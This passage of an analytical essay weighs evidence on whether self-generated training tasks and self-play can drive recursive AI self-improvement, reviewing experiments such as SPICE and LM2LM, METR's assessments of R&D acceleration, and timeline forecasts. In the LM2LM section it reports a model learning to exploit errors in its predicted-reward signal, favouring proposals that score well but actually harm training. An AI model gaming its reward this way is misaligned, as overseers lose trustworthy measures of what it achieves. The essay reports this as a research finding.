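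Nobody knows whether real mathematics is connected like the tree or like the chain. The theory also assumes that some prover of the chosen type can learn each new, larger set, so it ignores any limit on the model's size. And even if the number of theorems grows exponentially, the new ones could just be more arithmetic exercises. The padded theorems in Bailey and colleagues' experiments show the same weakness. Chen and Li recognise this problem and propose a conjecturer that favours varied theorems.

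Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use epiplexity to argue that lasting improvement through self-play has three requirements. The proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver, the model's size or thinking time must grow, and the system must look for outside material that suits its current level. They measured epiplexity in small self-play runs with Absolute Zero's three task types. It fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising, which is consistent with their argument. They didn't build a system that meets all three requirements, so they haven't tested whether meeting them would produce lasting improvement.

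### Documents as a source of new tasks

SPADE lost almost all its variety without documents, but its proposer wrote games rather than questions about what the documents said. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested documents as a source of both questions and answers. One model plays two roles. The Challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage, which the Reasoner has to answer without seeing the passage. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Reasoner is right half the time.

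One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance to the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Later, it generated a question about the distance between an imaginary planet with perfect solar eclipses and its star, which requires reasoning about proportions.

The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. In the "fixed writer" column, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions but was not itself trained.

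| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed writer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE had the best average every time. The exact margins are somewhat uncertain, because seven of its eleven scores with OctoThinker-8B exactly match the best score of another method.

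A more direct test removed the documents from SPICE itself. The 4-billion-parameter model then scored 40.7 instead of 43.9, so about 60% of the gain didn't depend on documents. The kind of document also affected what the model learned, as it should if documents supply information. Training on mathematical texts alone gave an average of 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while training on a general collection gave 44.4 and 37.0.

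But most of these scores come from a single attempt at each question. They show that documents make self-play more effective, but not whether the model can now solve problems it previously couldn't solve in a thousand attempts.

### Problems the starting model never solved

Some RL-trained models stay ahead at large k. ProRL kept its lead on three types of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues show. Of the 48 questions its second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics. But such gains can be temporary. On two maths benchmarks, the number of solvable questions rose during RL training but ended lower than it started.

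*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a curriculum raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR. The method samples many attempts to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, and a teacher provides guidance on a small number of problems where every attempt failed. Once some attempts succeed, RL can reinforce the new approach. This supports the view that RL can extend what a model can do, but the decisive step comes from a teacher, so it isn't evidence that a training loop can do this without outside help.

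Failing a problem in all 256 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve it. The true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. After 8,192 failures, the limit is about 0.04%.

The clearest evidence that self-made tasks can add new abilities comes from Self-Guided Self-Play, which proved some theorems that a long run of ordinary RL never did. The proofs are formal, so guessing can't explain them. But Self-Guided Self-Play made more attempts than the ordinary RL run, and it wasn't compared with the starting model given the same number of attempts.

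## What the evidence implies for timelines to recursive self-improvement

Whether self-made tasks bring recursive self-improvement closer depends on three separate claims:

- Models can write tasks that improve the models trained on them.
- This speeds up AI research as a whole.
- Each generation of models designs enough better tasks to keep research accelerating.

The experiments described so far show that models can write useful tasks, at least when a program can check the answers. The evidence that this speeds up research is indirect, because the companies that would know publish few details. Hardly anyone has tested whether task design keeps improving from one generation of models to the next.

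A survey from November 2026, *What Improves, Who Drives It* by Liu, Feng and colleagues, helps to keep these claims apart. It separates a system from its improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes to the system. If X is the system, Φ is the feedback and I is the improver, version k produces the next version by

X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k; Φ_k).

Ordinary training improves a model but leaves the improver, the process that produces the improvements, unchanged. Recursive self-improvement requires the improver to get better too, and a model can become much better at its tasks without becoming better at producing further improvements. The survey arranges existing work into seven milestones, from revising a single answer to recursive self-improvement, and generating environments is the fourth. In Absolute Zero and SPADE, part of the improver does change because the task-writer shares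 the solver's weights, but the reward formulas, checks and learning algorithm stay as people wrote them.

### How much faster research could go

A simple sum shows why faster task-writing might have a limited effect on research as a whole. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose building environments takes 30% of a laboratory's research effort, and AI makes that part ten times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The same research then takes

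0.7 + 0.3/10 = 0.73

of the original time, so it goes 1/0.73, or about 1.37 times, faster. If environments took no time at all, the speed-up would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory keeps doing the same mix of work. It could instead spend as much effort on environments as before and get ten times as many. The benefit would then depend on how quickly the returns from extra environments diminish. In Agent-World, more environments kept helping, but the gains shrank after the first 500.

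More environments also need more compute to train on. Ryan Greenblatt estimated the costs in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. An AI company could plausibly spend $1 billion on environments, which would buy a million of them at $1,000 each. Training on one hard software task might take 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000. Greenblatt suggested it could be reasonable to spend about as much on making an environment as on training with it.

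If a company spent equal amounts on environments and training, free environments would halve the cost per task, so the same budget would cover twice as many tasks. Any further savings would have to come from cheaper training.

### What keeps a loop going

As a second illustrative calculation, suppose the first round of improvement raises some measure of ability by 10 points, and each later round's gain is a fixed multiple r of the previous one. If r is below 1, the total gain can never exceed 10/(1 − r).

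| Ratio r | Total after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | none |
| 1.2 | 10 | 74.4 | 259.6 | none |

If each round yields half the gain of the last, the total gain approaches twice the first. If the ratio of each round's gain to the previous one's is fixed, the total grows without limit only when that ratio is at least 1. At exactly 1, progress is steady and accelerates only if the rounds get shorter.

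The loops in earlier sections mostly had ratios well below 1. Agent-World's second round of targeted tasks added about a quarter as much as the first on database work, and R-Zero eventually got worse. But benchmark points are a crude measure, since the last few points on a test can be the hardest to gain. These experiments also kept the model's size and the training method fixed, whereas a laboratory's next generation usually has more compute and better algorithms. Even if task design alone has a ratio below 1, the laboratory's overall progress could have a higher one.

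### The case for a feedback loop

The best argument for a self-improvement loop is that environments are software. Models that are better at programming can write more complicated environments with sounder verifiers, and training on these should make the next models better at programming. A developer can also check much of the work easily, by running the code and having a model attempt the task. The argument depends on better models setting up better training. The grid-puzzle experiment is a small example of this, since the latest checkpoint set up better training than the original model did.

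Greenblatt wrote that models making their own environments could make progress faster than exponential, through the same mechanism as automating other AI research. He expected the effect to build gradually, because models that can't yet build good environments alone can already help people build mediocre ones. He saw no reason to expect a sudden change once models could do the whole job. One reader objected that he was giving too little weight to a plausible route to recursive self-improvement.

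Greenblatt's main argument was that forecasters shouldn't count better environments twice. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) noted that a large increase in RL training had produced no very large jump in ability. Some people replied that the environments had been poor and that good ones would soon cause a jump. Greenblatt answered that companies had been improving their environments all along, and that this probably caused a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025.

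On this view, the steady trend in AI progress is the sum of many advances, each of which looks dramatic to the people working on it. Without new ones, progress would slow. Better environments are among these advances, so adding their effect to the trend would count it twice. Greenblatt counted perhaps two breakthroughs in the previous 20 years that had clearly broken the trend. One was deep learning at large scale, and the other may have been scaling up models trained to predict text.

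The argument is a persuasive reason not to expect a jump in progress merely because environments will improve. It is weaker against a feedback loop, because we can't infer from a trend that formed when people built the environments what will happen when models build them. Better environments could still matter a great deal even if the argument is right, and Greenblatt thought they would be a substantial part of what drove progress over the following year or two.

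### How the argument has held up

One test of the argument is how fast progress has been since. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt put its historical doubling time at around 210 days, falling to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months (110 days) by November 2026. METR has changed its tasks over this period, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

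A post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, already put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. RL spending can grow much faster than total spending only while it is a small part of the total. Growth on this measure hasn't slowed yet, but it hasn't accelerated further since that post either.

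Greenblatt tentatively guessed that models would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to build good environments mostly by themselves, and he expected them to reach it around 2028. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours, but at 50% reliability. If the 80% horizon were a fifth as long and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 24 hours in about eight months, in mid-2027. The one-fifth ratio is only an assumption, but the result suggests that models will reach 24 hours somewhat sooner than he expected.

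Greenblatt's expectation for 2026 also looks too low now. He expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), while METR estimates about 2 times for one leading company. This counts against his forecast of reasonably steady progress. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning environments caused the faster progress, because nobody has published how much of the acceleration comes from them.

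### What is known about research inside the companies

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on pretraining, RL and computing, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

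METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. The figure is consistent with taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times more productive, because research also needs compute, which doesn't automatically increase when employees work faster.

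The first illustrative calculation assumed that building environments takes about 30% of research effort, so even doing it instantly would make research only 1.43 times faster. The true share isn't public, but if it is about 30%, automating environment-building can't explain all of METR's estimate, and models must also be speeding up other work, such as writing research code and running experiments.

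Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case relies heavily on an index that combines benchmark scores, and on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone.

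Anthropic also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that meeting the threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI, rather than more compute, as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

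METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers an earlier date and is more cautious. It says Anthropic's models as of mid-July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Surveys of employees are weaker evidence. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on asking staff how they used the company's models. METR (2026) concluded in a May review that the survey provided little information about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

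### Is choosing what to train one general skill?

Designing a task involves deciding which abilities are worth training and what would count as success, as well as writing the code. If making these decisions is one general skill, often called research taste, a model that improves at it in one subject should improve in others too. If it is a collection of separate skills, each subject will need its own experts and feedback, and a feedback loop in programming may not extend far beyond programming.

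METR's latest tests give some support to the second view. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

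An AI evaluation has much the same parts as an RL task, including instructions, software and a way to score the result, so METR's test is close to a test of whether models can design RL tasks without much guidance. But METR's standard was probably higher than a training task needs to meet. Experts have to learn something new about leading models from an evaluation, while a model can still get good practice from an unoriginal task.

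Lin and colleagues offer evidence that research judgement can be trained. In their system, LM2LM, Qwen3.8-27B proposes changes to how small language models learn from text, such as a different architecture or optimiser. The gain from a proposal is the reference model's error on unseen text minus the new model's error.

Measuring that gain directly would cost far too much. Training one model of 486 million parameters takes about 45 GPU-hours. A typical RL run would need to score 25,600 proposals, which comes to 1,152,000 GPU-hours, or more than $16 million. In LM2LM, GPT-6-sol therefore predicts the gains, and the run proceeds as follows:

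1. The researchers carry out 100 experiments, and GPT-6-sol reads the results.
2. Qwen writes groups of eight proposals, GPT-6-sol predicts their gains, and RL favours the proposals with the highest predictions.
3. At three points in the run, GPT-6-astra implements some of the current proposals with the highest predictions, and the software trains the resulting models.
4. GPT-6-sol receives these true results before it scores any more proposals.

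The third step matters because Qwen learns to exploit mistakes in the predictions. One change to the optimiser for a model called NanoChat had a predicted gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 on the system's scale, but its true gain was −1.46. The share of NanoChat proposals that changed the training method in this way grew from 30% to 79% without new results, but fell to 8% with them. By step 128, the uncorrected predictions ranked pairs of proposals correctly only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

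The table shows results on tasks that Qwen hadn't trained on. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, and negative numbers mean the proposals made the models worse. For the last column, Lin and colleagues trained a separate version without any experiments on the Qwen3 family.

| Who made the proposals | Average gain | Harmful proposals | Average gain on the unseen Qwen3 family |
|---|---|---|---|
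| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70.4% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records | 4.0 | 40.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 52.5% | 20.2 |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 records | 6.2 | 29.6% | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 39.2% | 53.7 |

The trained model outperformed GPT-6-sol, even though its reward came from GPT-6-sol's predictions. GPT-6-sol was apparently better at ranking proposals than at generating them. The whole process, including the RL training, cost $56,100, slightly less than the $60,000 it cost to collect 300 records.

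The gain on an unfamiliar model family suggests that Qwen learned something more general than a list of tricks for particular models. But this is much narrower than a single skill of choosing what to train, because every task had the same human-chosen goal of predicting text better. Qwen proposed changes to much smaller models rather than to itself, and GPT-6-astra did the programming. LM2LM improves one part of a system for improving models, and no experiment tested whether the better models it produces would propose better changes.

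### Two generations of a model that trains itself

Another October 2026 experiment did repeat the process. In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B organise copies of itself into teams. The teams worked on research projects that GPT-5.5 had written in advance. These projects were in finance, robotics and pharmacy, and involved tasks such as testing a trading strategy and writing a report on it.

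The model first writes a plan for a team of its copies, with a role for each and rules about what each passes on. It runs the plan, compares the result with its best so far and revises the plan. It then runs each project's best plan 18 times, ranks the attempts and trains to imitate the best 15. The training examples leave out the plan, so the model has to learn to organise the work by itself. The updated model then fills every role in the next generation.

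Two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the results on three projects kept out of training. Excluding ties, the first generation beat the original in 53.9% of judgements, the second beat the first in 60.8%, and the second beat the original in 69.9%. Taken at face value, the second generation's gain was larger than the first's, which is the pattern recursive self-improvement requires.

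Three projects are too few to establish that pattern, and the other tests don't repeat it clearly:

| Test | Original | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programming) | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| DSBench (data science) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| Agreement with outside judges when comparing results | 73% | 91% | 93% |

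The gains on ScienceAgentBench were 1.6 and then 1.3 points, and the standard deviation between trials was around 2 points. The model's judgement improved a lot in the first generation and very little in the second, though by then it had little room left to improve.

Part of the improvement may also come from learning to delegate at all, which a model can do only once. The original model successfully delegated work to a copy of itself in 1 of 110 attempts, the first generation in 48, and the second in 87. Once a model delegates nearly every time, further gains have to come from delegating better.

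The model became better at planning even though it had trained only on attempts at the projects, which is the most relevant finding for a feedback loop. When the original model carried out its own plans and the first generation's, it did better with the first generation's in 64% of comparisons. So learning to do the work also improved part of the process that produces the training data. This supports the idea that some judgement carries over from solving tasks to designing practice for them.

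Lee and colleagues also looked for what limited the loop's speed. Replacing only the judge with GPT-5.5 helped less than replacing both the judge and the planner, so they conclude that planning was the bigger bottleneck. The projects stayed the same throughout, so the experiment is evidence about a model improving its working methods and doesn't show that each generation can design better tasks.

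### Limits on how fast a loop could run

Even a very good task-writer would have to wait for some kinds of feedback. A proposed change to training may work on small models but fail on large ones, and Greenblatt notes that companies get only one or a few attempts at their largest training runs. LM2LM shows that predictions can replace most of the experiments in a narrow setting, but also that they quickly go wrong without new measurements.

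Feedback from outside the computer can be slower still. Lee and colleagues give the example of nuclear fusion, where a single plasma simulation study may take more than 120 million CPU-hours. A model could write thousands of fusion tasks in that time, but it couldn't check which of them reflected how a reactor behaves. Feedback is much faster in programming, which is one reason to expect a self-improvement loop there first.

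Human judgement of goals is harder to quantify. People decide whether a new ability is worth having and whether a higher reward reflects what they wanted. If models take over these decisions too, the loop goes faster, but errors in the goals can carry over from one generation to the next. If people keep making the decisions, the time they need becomes a larger share of the total as everything else speeds up.

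None of these limits implies a particular date for recursive self-improvement. Companies can run many small experiments at once, and most AI research doesn't have to wait for slow physical experiments. METR did not observe a bottleneck at Anthropic, which is evidence that the limits aren't yet severe in practice, although outsiders can't examine the analysis behind that finding.

### What the forecasts depend on

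The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed the dates only slightly, but added evidence from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue.

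METR's report on Anthropic then prompted a much larger change. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their August model had predicted much slower progress, and even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 times by November.

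The table shows the methods behind the November forecast.

| What the method uses | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
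| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 |

The estimates are not fully independent, because several use data from the same company and most assume that a period of unusually fast progress will continue. The February date also becomes later when the model has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. The staff reports have the weaknesses that METR identified in such surveys.

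None of these methods takes the quality of self-designed tasks as an input. If such tasks stopped improving, the forecasts would change only to the extent that the tasks contribute to current progress. Companies could still buy environments from people, use models to speed up human task-writers, or make gains from better algorithms, more compute and faster experiments. Forecasts that extend a trend would still hold if these advances made up for the loss, as we would expect from Greenblatt's argument about improvements already reflected in the trend.

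Davidson's model and the AI Futures Project's full model depend more on feedback, because they assume that better AI speeds up further research. Cotra's extrapolation does too, because it implies superintelligence within a year only if the acceleration compounds. The feedback in all three could come from any part of AI research, so a stall in task design would weaken these forecasts without ruling them out.

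The evidence casts far more doubt on forecasts that rely on models training themselves indefinitely on their own tasks. These forecasts assume that each generation can find tasks that are new, useful and correctly scored, without steady help from people or stronger models. The published self-play systems haven't shown this over a long run, and if future models plateaued as those systems did, self-improvement would stop.

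AI could speed up the development of its successors even if generated RL tasks stopped improving, because it could also help improve pretraining. A model in pretraining learns to predict existing text, so it needs neither a task-writer nor a verifier. LM2LM's proposed changes to pretraining are a small-scale example of how a model could help.
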